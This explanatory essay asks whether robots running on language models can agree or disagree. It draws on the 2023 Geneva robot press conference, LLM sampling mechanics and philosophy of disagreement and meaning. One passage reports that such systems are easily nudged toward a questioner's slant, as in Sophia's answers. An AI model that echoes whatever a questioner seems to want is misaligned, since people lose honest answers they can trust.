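# Can robots driven by language models agree or disagree with one another?

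## The Geneva press conference and how such robots produce speech

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It writes by repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the text. Some makers of humanoid robots have connected such programs to microphones, loudspeakers and motorised faces, so that a person can ask a question aloud and hear an answer. When two of these robots give conflicting answers, people tend to report that the robots disagree. Whether such a report can be true depends on what produced the sentences, which is a question of engineering, and on what disagreement requires, which is a question of philosophy. Disagreement may require two beliefs, two assertions, or at least two parties who stand by their words.

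### The question about regulation

On 7 July 2023 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, ended its AI for Good summit in Geneva with a press conference at which reporters questioned nine humanoid robots. Many of the robots had their makers beside them. Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit* includes a transcript of the answers. (To write that a robot "said" something commits nobody to more than that the words came out of its loudspeaker.)

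A reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether there should be global regulation of the robots' capabilities, "even though that could constrain your potential". Desdemona, a robot that performs as a rock singer, answered first: "I don't believe in limitations. Only opportunities." It went on to talk about exploring the universe and making the world a playground. Ai-Da, a robot that paints portraits, then said that many prominent voices in AI were suggesting regulation for some forms of AI, and added, "And I agree." It named Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, as someone whose opinions mattered, and called for urgent discussion.

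AFP's report, carried by ScienceAlert, described the panel as "split" on regulation. Reuters, in a report carried by Gulf Times, wrote of "mixed responses" and called Desdemona "more defiant". Slashdot's summary said two robots "seemed to disagree", with a bracketed question about whether machines that synthesise sentences from language models can agree or disagree at all. But the columnist John Breeden, who followed the session online, wrote in *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (Nextgov, 2023) that most of the robots seemed to agree on caution, transparency and even regulation.

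Nothing in the transcript suggests that either robot was replying to the other. Both answers follow the AFP reporter's question, and neither mentions the other robot. Ai-Da's "I agree" refers explicitly to the prominent voices, and Desdemona answered too early to be responding to Ai-Da. A reader of the Reuters report could easily think otherwise, because Reuters quoted Ai-Da first and introduced Desdemona with a "But". Other accounts altered the exchange further. The edited three-minute film in the United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023) includes Desdemona's answer and cuts to the audience clapping, but omits Ai-Da entirely. PC Gamer's *Bizarroland UN press stunt sees AI robots lined up* presents a speech about the "AI revolution" as Desdemona's answer on regulation, but in the transcript that speech answers a much later question about when the robot would hit the big time.

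If Ai-Da's microphone was live while Desdemona's loudspeaker was running, Desdemona's words may have entered the text from which Ai-Da's answer came. Nothing in the answer's wording suggests this, but only the system's logs could rule it out.

The other exchange that made headlines did include a reply, but to a human. A reporter asked whether humanoid robots might govern better than people do, citing the "numerous disastrous decisions" made by human leaders. Sophia, a robot built by Hanson Robotics, answered that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently and effectively than humans because they lack the biases and emotions that cloud decisions. Its maker objected that all of Sophia's data came from people and so would contain their biases, and he asked whether the best decisions might come from humans and AI cooperating. Sophia then answered that humans and AI working together "can create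 an effective synergy".

Reuters' report that Sophia had revised its statement is half right. The claim about superior leaders disappeared, and the maker's suggestion replaced it almost word for word. But the new answer also described AI as providing "unbiased data", which the maker had just denied. AFP's report joined Sophia's lines from before and after the objection and left the objection out, so they read as one continuous speech.

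### From a question to a spoken answer

Designs differ between makers, and some of the robots in Geneva may have worked differently, but a robot that runs on a language model typically goes through the following stages.

Speech recognition comes first. A microphone picks up the room, and software turns the sound into written words. The software also has to guess when a speaker has finished, often from a pause, and in Geneva at least one robot guessed badly. A reporter from Al Jazeera had got as far as "As AI becomes more powerful and more sophisticated" when Ameca, a robot by the British firm Engineered Arts, cut in with a remark about how exciting AI's progress was. Later a Reuters reporter asked Ameca when robots would "hit the mainstream" and when there would be "lots of you" on the planet. The reply contained an assurance that there would be "No hitting involved", and then began a sentence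 about luck. Written records of the event suffer from the same sort of slip: the United Nations' list of shots has Sophia claiming that AI can provide "done by A that", where Slashdot and AFP have "unbiased data". In a design of this kind the language model receives the transcript and never the sound, so a misheard word is simply the word it gets. (Some newer models take in sound directly, which removes the separate transcript but not the possibility of error.)

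Next, the software assembles a text. It begins with the system prompt, standing instructions that usually describe the character the robot should speak as and how long its answers should be. The conversation so far follows, and the newest question comes last. The model does not change between turns, so a robot's third answer can take account of its first only because the software sends the first answer again as part of the text.

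Everything in that text can affect the continuation, including the slant of a question. The reporter's question to Sophia had ended on the disastrous decisions of human leaders, and in Breeden's experience most such systems are easy to nudge towards whatever the questioner seems to want. In the texts a model learns from, answers to loaded questions often accept the slant, and polite replies to corrections often accept the correction. So a language model could readily have produced both Sophia's boast and her retreat without any change of mind. This explanation assumes that a language model produced them.

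Now the model computes. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for the text in front of it it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$, the "temperature", is a number the system's operator sets. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring tokens.

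The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model score the whole vocabulary again for the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

A speech synthesiser then reads the finished text aloud, or starts reading while the rest is still arriving. In Geneva, according to Slashdot, Desdemona pronounced "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as "aggy", as a synthesiser does when it processes an abbreviation as a word. The mispronunciation indicates that Desdemona's line existed as written text before it was spoken, but not who or what wrote it.

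In the last step, software animates the face. It matches lip movements to the sounds and adds blinks, glances and expressions, either by rule or from labels that the language model writes alongside its answer. People often read attitudes into these expressions. When a reporter asked Ameca whether it meant to rebel against its creator, Fortune (2023) reported speculation, based on the robot's reaction, that it was not pleased with the question. PC Gamer's writer saw something "almost scornful" in Ameca's face as it promised to be honest. Such expressions may come from a different program than the words do. If so, they don't show how the words were produced, let alone any attitude behind them.

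### The same question twice, and the same model twice

Because the model draws tokens at random, a second run can produce a different answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the question about regulation a model gives "Yes" a score of 2, "No" a score of 1 and "Perhaps" a score of 0, and no other token is possible. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and two independent runs will begin with different words 49 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are about 87, 12 and just under 2 per cent, and the first words will differ 23 per cent of the time.

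The first word shapes the rest of the answer. Once the model has produced "No", the likely continuations are reasons against regulation. The answer can be fluent, well argued and confident, but a different first word would have led to an equally fluent case for regulation. On questions like this, real models often score one first word far above the others, and then nearly every run begins the same way. An audience that hears one answer cannot tell whether the model nearly always begins that way or could easily have argued the other side.

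Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the top-scoring token, which removes the deliberate randomness. The robot may still answer the same question differently at the next press conference, because the speech recogniser may transcribe the question slightly differently, the earlier conversation will differ, and the company that runs the model may have replaced it with a new version.

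A change of system prompt has a larger and more predictable effect. For example, the same language model might receive two texts that both end with the AFP reporter's question. One begins with an instruction to speak as a rock singer who dislikes rules and wants to thrill a crowd, and the other with an instruction to speak as a painter who worries about the misuse of technology. The model's internal numbers are the same in both cases, but the different instructions change the probabilities of its possible replies, making a line against limits likely from the singer and a call for caution likely from the painter.

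A persona is the character a model speaks as, whether by instruction or by training. An instance is a model together with the particular text it is continuing. A single model can run thousands of instances at once, under any number of personas, so two instances with different personas could speak through two robots at the same podium. The audience would see robots with contrasting temperaments but could not tell by watching whether they ran on one model or two.

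It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Geneva. The United Nations' write-up introduces Desdemona as a rock star robot "on a mission to share her belief" in AI's power to change the world for the better. A system prompt might use similar wording, but so might a brief for a human scriptwriter, so the description doesn't show how the robot's lines were produced.

### Where the words came from

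So the first thing to check, before anyone asks what a robot thinks, is who or what composed its sentences. There are four main candidates:

- A script. Somebody wrote the lines in advance and fixed their order.
- A human operator, who speaks or types through the robot during the event.
- A prepared answer. Somebody wrote it earlier, and software plays it when a question matches a topic or a keyword.
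- A language model, which composes the answer on the spot.

Mixtures of these methods are common. A maker can have a language model draft answers the week before and keep the good ones, or can store prepared answers for the expected questions and leave the rest to a model. The difference matters because in the first three cases a person chose the words. If writers at two firms gave their robots opposing lines about regulation, there may well be a disagreement, but it would be between the writers. Whether the robot then works as its maker's mouthpiece is a question about assertion.

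*Working together for a better AI future*, published the following week by ITU, the organiser, describes the questions and answers as "spontaneous, unscripted". An Associated Press report from the day of the press conference, carried by KSAT as *UN tech agency rolls out human-looking robots for questions* (2023), noted that the organisers had not specified how far people had scripted or programmed the answers. It added that some of the robots could produce preprogrammed responses, according to their documentation. The two accounts can both be true, because a press conference is unscripted in one sense if nobody has seen the questions beforehand, even if a robot gives a preprogrammed answer to a predictable question about regulation.

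Reuters also reported that many of the nine robots had recently received generative-AI upgrades, but did not say which ones. It added that the sophistication of the robots' responses surprised even their inventors. Generative AI includes language models as well as programs that make images and sound. Fortune repeated the point about the upgrades three days later, quite possibly from the same wire report.

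PC Gamer's writer also found it unclear how scripted the session was, and noticed that certain phrases seemed to trigger the robots' replies before the questioner had finished. He was suspicious of the long pauses too. Organisers had told reporters to blame the internet connection, and DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) repeated this explanation without comment. The explanation is reasonable for a robot whose language model runs on a distant server, but it is just as reasonable for one whose speech recognition runs there or whose operator is in another building.

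The transcript gives better evidence than any of these general statements, because mistakes are hard to script. Asked about going mainstream, Ameca replied "No hitting involved". No writer would have prepared that answer, and a human operator would probably have heard the question correctly. It looks as if software received a garbled version of the question and composed a reply to fit it. Nadine, a robot modelled on the Geneva professor Nadia Thalmann, gave a similarly odd reply when Thalmann asked whether it would destroy jobs. It said "No, I don't sing, but I can help with jobs", and then gave a sensible short speech on automation.

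The table shows the evidence for the seven robots that have any. The makers are listed as in ITU's April announcement (ITU, 2023).

| Robot | Maker or presenter | Evidence on the origin of its words | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai-Da | Aidan Meller | Its answer on regulation fits the question closely | Whether a person or a program composed it |
| Desdemona | Jam Galaxy Band | The playground turns up in three of its four answers | Whether a person or a program composed them |
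| Sophia | Hanson Robotics | It sometimes uses lines by the company's writers, according to KSAT | Which Geneva answers, if any, were theirs |
| Ameca | Engineered Arts | It interrupted at pauses and built misheard words into its answers | Which program composed the answers |
| Nadine | University of Geneva | It answered a question about destroying jobs with "I don't sing" | Which program composed the answers |
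| Grace | SingularityNET | It took "five" and "10 years" from a follow-up question into its next answer | Whether it had rehearsed topics with its team |
| Geminoid | Hiroshi Ishiguro | Captions in Gulf Times call it "tele-operated" | Whether it spoke at all; the transcript gives it no answer |

The April announcement also listed two robots named Beonmi and 4NE-1, and photographs from the day show a robot named Mika that was not on the list. The transcript attributes no answers to any of the three. Geminoid was operated remotely, which does not affect the exchange about regulation but does mean that the organisers' phrase for the whole panel, "AI-enabled humanoid", covered quite different kinds of machine.

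The evidence is thin for the remaining two robots, which matter most. Desdemona's playground phrase could be a prepared catchphrase, or it could equally come from a system prompt and have been reused by a language model, as models often do. One exchange is weak evidence of live processing. When asked how it feels to perform on stage, Desdemona first gave a general message of love and understanding, then talked about performing on stage after its maker repeated the question in simpler words. A prepared answer triggered by a keyword would produce the same result.

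Ai-Da's answer on regulation is long, orderly and exactly on topic. A good language model could have written it, or a press officer who expected the question at a summit about AI governance. When the moderator later asked Ai-Da when its big moment would come, the answer opened with "Art is what we feel when we are in the moment". A keyword match on "moment" may have brought up a stored reflection on art, or a model may have been following its persona. Meller told AFP the same day that regulation was a "big problem" because it was never going to catch up with the pace of development. His comment does not show how Ai-Da's answer on regulation was produced, and the answer does not simply repeat it.

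So both robots may have run on language models, or only one of them, or neither. A careful reporter would have written that two robots gave contrasting answers of unknown origin.

### Robots on the programme in Lisbon

Three years later, reporting had not got much better at explaining how robots produce speech. Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, listed humanoid robots as official speakers for the first time in November 2026, according to Africanews' *Portugal* (2026). IOL's *Lisboa recebe mais uma Web Summit* counted four of them on the programme. Luka, a robot made by the Chinese company Agibot, welcomed the audience in several languages and said it was very happy to be there, according to ABC Color's *Luka, el robot que puede ser recepcionista, guía o guardia de seguridad* (2026). None of these reports explains how the robots' lines were produced. A greeting in several languages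 is easy to prepare in advance, but a language model can also produce one.

Reports disagree even about whether the speaker was a robot or a human. The Greek news site iefimerida's *Web Summit 2026* (2026) credited Agibot's A3 robot with jokes mocking two competitors, Tesla and Figure. Koetsier (2026), in *Robot Trash Talk At Web Summit As Agibot Disses Tesla, Figure, Unitree*, attributed jokes about the same companies to a human, Agibot's William Shi, who said that Figure's robots work but "never dance", while those of a third rival, Unitree, "only dance, never work!" Koetsier's version deserves more trust because it names the man and quotes him, although robot and man may both have told jokes. Koetsier added that the robots on the speakers' list struggled with questions and needed some time to wake up.

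## What it takes for two speakers to agree or disagree

The origin of the two Geneva answers on regulation is unknown, but their wording is on record, so anyone can check whether what Desdemona said conflicts with what Ai-Da said. Answers that sound opposed are often compatible. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) took the opinions about AI that guests voiced on Lex Fridman's podcast and paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker on the same topic. They then asked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity, 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs conflicted, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about AI companions had therefore usually said things that one person could believe together. Language models made these judgements,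 so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap between the topics is wide.

### Being in disagreement and having a disagreement

Saying that two people disagree can mean that their views conflict or that they are arguing. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne drew this distinction in *Relativism and Monadic Truth* (2009), and MacFarlane built on it in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014). His example of the first sense is that the Greeks and the Indians disagreed about whether to burn or bury the dead long before travellers such as Herodotus told either people about the other. His earlier paper, *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006), describes two research groups that investigate an epidemic, each unaware of the other. One concludes that it probably came from birds, the other that it probably came from spores in the soil. Someone who reads both reports can say that the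 groups already disagree, and the groups will accept this when they meet.

Disagreement in this sense is a state, whereas arguing is an activity, and people can argue without being in that state. Two people who share every relevant view may argue because each has misunderstood the other, or because one is playing devil's advocate.

MacFarlane takes the state of disagreement to be more basic than the activity, because he thinks people who are having a disagreement must take their views to conflict. His own example of a devil's advocate seems to be a counterexample, since she knows that she shares the other person's view. But the activity still depends on the state in a weaker sense, because she acts as if their views conflicted, and nobody could explain what she is acting out without mentioning the state.

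The state of disagreement can also outlast the argument. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, describes giving up a dispute with a neighbour about climate change. They have stopped arguing because they no longer see the point, but they disagree as much as before.

As far as the transcript shows, Desdemona and Ai-Da did not argue in Geneva, but they may still have been in a state of disagreement, as two strangers can be when they give opposite answers to the same pollster. Conversely, two chatbots instructed to debate regulation will produce what looks like an argument, whether or not they disagree.

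### Two tests for a conflict of views

MacFarlane's 2006 paper shows that two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a claim and the other rejects it. Suppose one person says "Joe is sitting" at two o'clock, and another denies it at three. Joe may have stood up in between. Perhaps the two people were talking about different claims, one about two o'clock and one about three. If so, two sentences that differ only by a "not" aren't enough to establish that a single claim is in dispute.

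In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane describes several kinds of disagreement, each with its own test, rather than looking for one true definition. In one kind, which he calls "noncotenability", a person disagrees with someone else's belief or attitude if she couldn't coherently adopt it without giving up one of her own. For example, George believes that all bankers are rich, and Sally believes that Vern is a poor banker. George disagrees with Sally's belief even if he has never heard of Vern, because he couldn't coherently adopt it and still believe that all bankers are rich.

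This test is sensitive enough to detect the disagreement between an atheist and an agnostic, and even between a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 80. It can also be too sensitive. Two of MacFarlane's colleagues pointed out to him that someone whose beliefs are already inconsistent cannot coherently adopt any view without first dropping another, so by this test he disagrees with everybody about everything. That would be a problem for using the test on any speaker, human or not, whose answers often contradict one another.

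The other test is whether both beliefs can be accurate, that is, true of the situations they concern. Suppose Andy thinks "I am eating a sandwich" and David thinks "I am not eating a sandwich". David couldn't adopt Andy's thought and keep his own, so they disagree by the first test. But both thoughts may well be accurate, since each is about the man who has it.

Two thoughts can also conflict by the second test but not by the first. At two o'clock Andy thinks "I am eating a sandwich", and at three David thinks "Nobody was eating a sandwich an hour ago". David could pick up a sandwich at three, think "I am eating a sandwich" and keep his belief about two o'clock, so his thought and Andy's do not conflict by the first test, even though they cannot both be right.

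The accuracy test comes closer to what people usually mean when they say that two parties disagree about a fact, which is that at least one of them is mistaken. It does not count the atheist and the agnostic as disagreeing, because an agnostic who suspends judgement is not mistaken even if the atheist is right. The test also relies on an undefined notion of one belief "precluding" the accuracy of another. This has to mean more than that the two beliefs cannot both be true. If someone denies a truth of arithmetic, his belief cannot be true together with any other, but that does not make him disagree with his neighbour about the weather. MacFarlane leaves the notion to intuition, which works well enough in ordinary cases.

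### Conflict in belief and conflict in attitude

Neither test settles whether people who want different things disagree. MacFarlane quotes Charles Stevenson, a mid-twentieth-century American moral philosopher, who distinguished "an opposition of beliefs, both of which cannot be true" from "an opposition of attitudes, both of which cannot be satisfied". By attitudes he meant states such as approving, preferring and wanting.

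Two speakers can want different things without being in this kind of conflict. MacFarlane imagines Meg and Peg looking at a cupcake. Meg wants to eat only the frosting and Peg wants to eat only the cake, so both can be satisfied. Alvin and Melvin have the same desire, to eat the whole cupcake, and at most one of them can get his way. It may sound odd to say that Alvin and Melvin disagree rather than compete, but it is natural to say that two citizens disagree if one wants a law on AI and the other wants none. Their desires differ, and they cannot both get what they want because the same law would apply to both.

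The sentence "AI should be regulated" can express either sort of conflict. A speaker may be forecasting that regulation would prevent more harm than it caused, and someone with a different forecast would contradict her. Or she may accept all of her opponent's forecasts and still favour regulation, because she cares more about avoiding disasters than about getting new products quickly.

Real disputes tend to mix disagreements about cause and effect with disagreements about values. One pair that Koçak and colleagues examined in detail was Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They differed over whether the gains would end up in few hands and whether the labour market would right itself without government action, which are questions of cause and effect. They also differed over whether the transition was worth the instability it would cause,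 and whether a change that benefits people on average calls for a policy response at all. Evidence could in principle settle only the first two questions.

If we treat the attitude as one more fact, so that "AI should be regulated" means "I favour regulating AI", the disagreement disappears. When one person says that she favours regulation and another says that he does not, both can be telling the truth about themselves. They contradict each other no more than two people who say "My name is John" and "My name is not John". MacFarlane calls this the problem of lost disagreement. Stevenson's distinction offers a way out, because both reports can be true even though the attitudes they report cannot both be satisfied.

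Philosophers dispute whether conflicts in attitude are a separate kind of disagreement from conflicts in belief. Frances and Matheson (2018), in *Disagreement*, argue that disagreements about what to do translate into disagreements in belief. For example, people who differ over whether to regulate AI differ over whether the claim "we should regulate AI" is true. MacFarlane's counterexample is a pair of acquaintances, Jane and Sarah, who believe all the same things about a man named Bob, though Jane likes him and Sarah hates him. MacFarlane argues that they disagree about Bob without disagreeing about what is true. A defender of translation could reply that Jane and Sarah must differ over whether Bob deserves to be liked. But people do dislike others whom they admit are likeable, so MacFarlane seems to have the stronger argument.

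Whether translation always works matters for machines. If it does, only something with beliefs can disagree over regulation. If it sometimes fails, something with preferences but no beliefs could disagree too.

### Disputes about how to use a word

Sometimes people argue only because they use a word in different senses. In a dialogue from *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, Albert and Barry argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. One uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, and the other uses it to mean an experience in somebody's mind. If they consider the vibrations and the experience separately, they have nothing left to argue about. Cohnitz and Marques write in *Disagreements* that some philosophers conclude that a merely verbal dispute concerns a pseudo-problem.

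Such differences can be large and hard to notice. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a survey that asked whether a person who has never skied, but has studied textbooks and videos on skiing, knows how to ski. In Japanese, 68 per cent of respondents said yes, compared with 19 per cent in English. In a second case, somebody gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. Here 79 per cent of the English speakers said the person knew how to sing, compared with 17 per cent of the Japanese speakers. Because the pattern reversed, a general tendency in one group to say yes cannot explain the results. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the usual Japanese translation of "knows how" expresses a different concept. If so, most people in both groups were right, and their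 opposite answers did not conflict.

But an argument about a word can also be worth having. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue this in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), using the example of an argument over whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. Both sides know what the horse did. They may even be using "athlete" in different senses, so that both are saying something true. They still disagree about which sense to adopt, and this matters to them because people honour athletes. Plunkett and Sundell call such an argument a metalinguistic negotiation. In Stevenson's terms it is a conflict in attitude, since a community cannot both extend the word to horses and keep it for humans.

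"Regulation" and "limitation" can be analyzed the same way. Imagine a law that requires companies to label text written by AI. One person says that this is regulation but not limitation, since the AI can still do everything it could before. Another says that every legal duty is a limitation. They might agree about every detail of the law. But "limitation" suggests a loss that somebody has to justify, so the choice of word affects which side has to argue its case.

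Neither robot in Geneva argued for one use of a word over another. That leaves the possibility that they were in the simpler situation of Albert and Barry, in which the two answers use different words for different things.

### Coincidence, acceptance and commitment

Agreement can also be a state. Two people who have never met agree that the Earth is round because both believe it. People who agree in this way on one question may still understand the subject differently. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, point out that early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and those who put the Sun there made much the same predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. They would have agreed about an eclipse despite their different models of the universe.

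A report that two speakers agree is weak evidence that they have said the same thing. Suppose a woman in Leeds and a man in Lisbon each say that the local team will win. A reporter could write that they agree that the local team will win, though they mean different teams. Cappelen and Hawthorne accept that such reports have this weakness, and that reports of disagreement do not. If the man had said that the local team would lose, nobody who knew that they meant different teams would report that the two disagreed about whether the local team would win.

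Agreeing with somebody usually takes more than happening to share their view. A person who says "I agree with Hinton" has to know of something Geoffrey Hinton said and endorse it, though Hinton doesn't have to know of her.

A third kind of agreement, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls a joint commitment, binds the parties. People enter into one when each openly shows readiness to uphold a view together with the others, as a single body would, and all of them know this. Nobody can then withdraw alone, and anyone who speaks against the view without warning gives the others grounds to complain. In one of Gilbert's examples, a poetry discussion group settles on an interpretation of a poem. A member who privately finds it far-fetched is still party to the agreement. If the members had all reached the same interpretation at home without discussing it, there would have been no joint commitment.

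Ai-Da's "And I agree" is worded as an endorsement of humans, the "prominent voices" in AI. Sophia's second answer about leadership looks like acceptance of its maker's suggestion. When the columnist John Breeden wrote that most of the robots seemed to agree, he can only have meant that their answers matched. None of the robots proposed a view for the panel to uphold, so there was no joint commitment for anyone to break.

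### What the two Geneva sentences say

Ai-Da's answer endorsed regulation for some forms of AI, but did not specify which forms or whether they included robots. Desdemona's answer, "I don't believe in limitations. Only opportunities", does not mention regulation. It is also unclear whether "don't believe in" means denying that limitations exist, as with ghosts, or disapproving of them, as with corporal punishment. The table compares four readings of Desdemona's line with Ai-Da's answer.

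| Reading of Desdemona's line | Could one speaker hold this and Ai-Da's view? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are no limits to what robots can do | Yes | Great powers are a common reason for wanting rules |
| Don't let anything hold you back | Yes | A motto for living takes no side on legislation |
| I dislike limits | Yes | People support many rules that they find irksome |
| It would be wrong to limit any form of AI | Not if regulation is a limit | Some regulation would then be both right and wrong |

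On the first three readings both of MacFarlane's tests find no conflict, and both speakers could get what they want. "Only opportunities" fits the motto especially well, as does the persona of a rock singer. The fourth reading needs help from further premises, and a little logic shows where they come in. Let $x$ stand for any form of AI, let $R(x)$ mean that $x$ should be regulated, and let $L(x)$ mean that it would be right to limit $x$. Then Ai-Da's answer and the fourth reading of Desdemona's come to this:

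$$\exists x\,R(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\,\neg L(x)$$

In words, at least one form of AI should be regulated, and there is no form of AI that it would be right to limit. These are consistent as they stand, because nothing yet connects $R$ with $L$. The connection has to come from a third premise, that to regulate something is to limit it:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(R(x)\rightarrow L(x)\bigr)$$

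Ai-Da's answer implies that some form of AI should be regulated. By the third premise, it would be right to limit that form of AI, but by Desdemona's view it would not. One speaker can no longer hold both views, and the views can't both be accurate. If they express wishes rather than beliefs, the wishes can't both be satisfied either, since regulating any form of AI would go against one and regulating none would go against the other.

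So it takes three additions to turn the pair of sentences into a conflict:

- "Limitations" has to include legal limits, and to cover the forms of AI that Ai-Da's answer was about. Somebody might want strict rules for autonomous weapons and none for robots that sing.
- Not believing in limitations has to mean rejecting them in every case, which is a good deal stronger than disliking them.
- Regulation has to be a kind of limitation. The labelling law is one reason for doubt.

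Listeners had some excuse for assuming all three premises. The reporter's question already treated regulation as a constraint, since it included the warning that regulation "could constrain your potential". Baker (2014), in *The Role of Disagreement in Semantic Theory*, allows that a shared assumption can bring two beliefs into conflict even when their contents are consistent on their own. If both answers took the reporter's assumption for granted, that assumption supplies the third premise. Desdemona had also been asked a yes-or-no question. People expect an answer to bear on the question, and the obvious way to read a rejection of limitations here is as a "no".

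Listeners routinely fill in what human speakers leave unstated. In the podcast study, 76 per cent of the conclusions rested on an argument with at least one unstated premise, and speakers were especially likely to leave out their values and definitions. Koçak and colleagues supplied the missing parts by assuming that each speaker meant the argument to be coherent. That is a fair assumption about a guest who talks for two hours. Whether it is fair for Desdemona's two short sentences depends on how they were produced. If a person or a language model composed them for this question, it is sensible to interpret them as a "no". If software played a stored catchphrase because it had detected the word "potential", there is no reason to think that the line was about regulation. The AFP report that the panel was "split" is therefore a natural interpretation of the answers, but it goes beyond their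 literal content.

Even if the interpretation is correct and the contents conflict, the robots might not disagree. Two fortune cookies can contain contradictory predictions, but they don't disagree, because a cookie asserts nothing. In another of MacFarlane's examples, two lawyers make contradictory assertions about a defendant while both privately believe that he is guilty. A single novelist can also write both sides of a quarrel with conviction. For the robots to disagree, at least two separate holders must have the conflicting beliefs or attitudes. For their answers to count as a disagreement in what they claim, each must also have asserted something.

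## Whether a robot's sentence is an assertion

To assert something is to present it as true and become answerable for it. Much speech is not assertion. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of a person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is meaningful and true, but the speaker has claimed nothing about Chad. A robot's sentence might also be meaningful without being an assertion, or the words might mean nothing when a robot produces them.

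The question of meaning arises only for lines a language model composed. If a scriptwriter wrote Desdemona's line, it means what the writer meant by it, and the only question is who asserted it.

### Does the sentence mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a sentence has a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have them.

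To show that intentions matter, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman named Sita who sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can all see what it is, so they naturally assume that she means the sports equipment, and on that interpretation her sentence is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, what Sita had in mind determined what she said, even though another interpretation was more natural.

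They argue that this affects all words, not only ambiguous ones, because any string of letters could have meant something else. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. To follow one set of conventions rather than another, a speaker needs some beliefs about what the words mean and an intention to convey something by them. These beliefs and intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat".

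They argue that a language model has nothing that could do this job. It receives text as tokens, which a program selects for efficiency rather than meaning, and the token for "bat" is the same whether the text is about caves or cricket. Engineers train the same kind of network on images, proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the network indicates which kind of data it is processing. Training adjusts a language model to predict tokens, so any implicit intention it has would be to predict tokens.

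On this view, if a language model produced Desdemona's "I don't believe in limitations", there is no fact about whether the line was a motto or a rejection of regulation. Listeners supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that this pretence is often useful. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer that mentions bats, will learn something by assuming that the answer is about animals.

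The argument about tokens is weaker than it looks, because "bat" has the same numerical representation only when it enters the model. Later layers recalculate that representation using the surrounding words, so "bat" in a text about caves soon differs from "bat" in a text about cricket. Whether this difference amounts to having two concepts is debatable, but the model can use it to tell the two uses apart.

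There is also some evidence that language models have states resembling intentions. Williams and Bayne cite Todd and colleagues (2023), who found compact patterns inside the models that correspond to tasks, such as translating English to Spanish or finding a word's opposite. Activating a pattern made the model do the task across a wide range of texts, and interfering with it could stop the model from doing so. Still, a readiness to translate is much less specific than an intention to say that AI needs regulation.

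### Words that arrive with a history

Other critics deny that a speaker needs such intentions. Semantic externalists hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), to whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, apply this to language models. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, because the proof was Gödel's. But she has still said something about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model gets its words from people's writing in much the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model receives more than a set of shapes, because the shapes have histories of meaningful use.

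Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a condition from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. Someone who picks up a name from other people has to intend to use it for the same person they do. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must amount to little more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

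Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the problem with an invented program, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank explains, in part, that programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. With different training data, the same program might have estimated people's political affiliations instead. Cappelen and Dever argue that causes outside a system can give its outputs meaning without depending on the system's attitudes. For instance, a name can refer to the main source of the information the system associates with it.

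This proposal has trouble with common names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if most of a chatbot's information under "Muhammad" comes from texts about a famous boxer, the proposal implies that the chatbot is talking about the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score.

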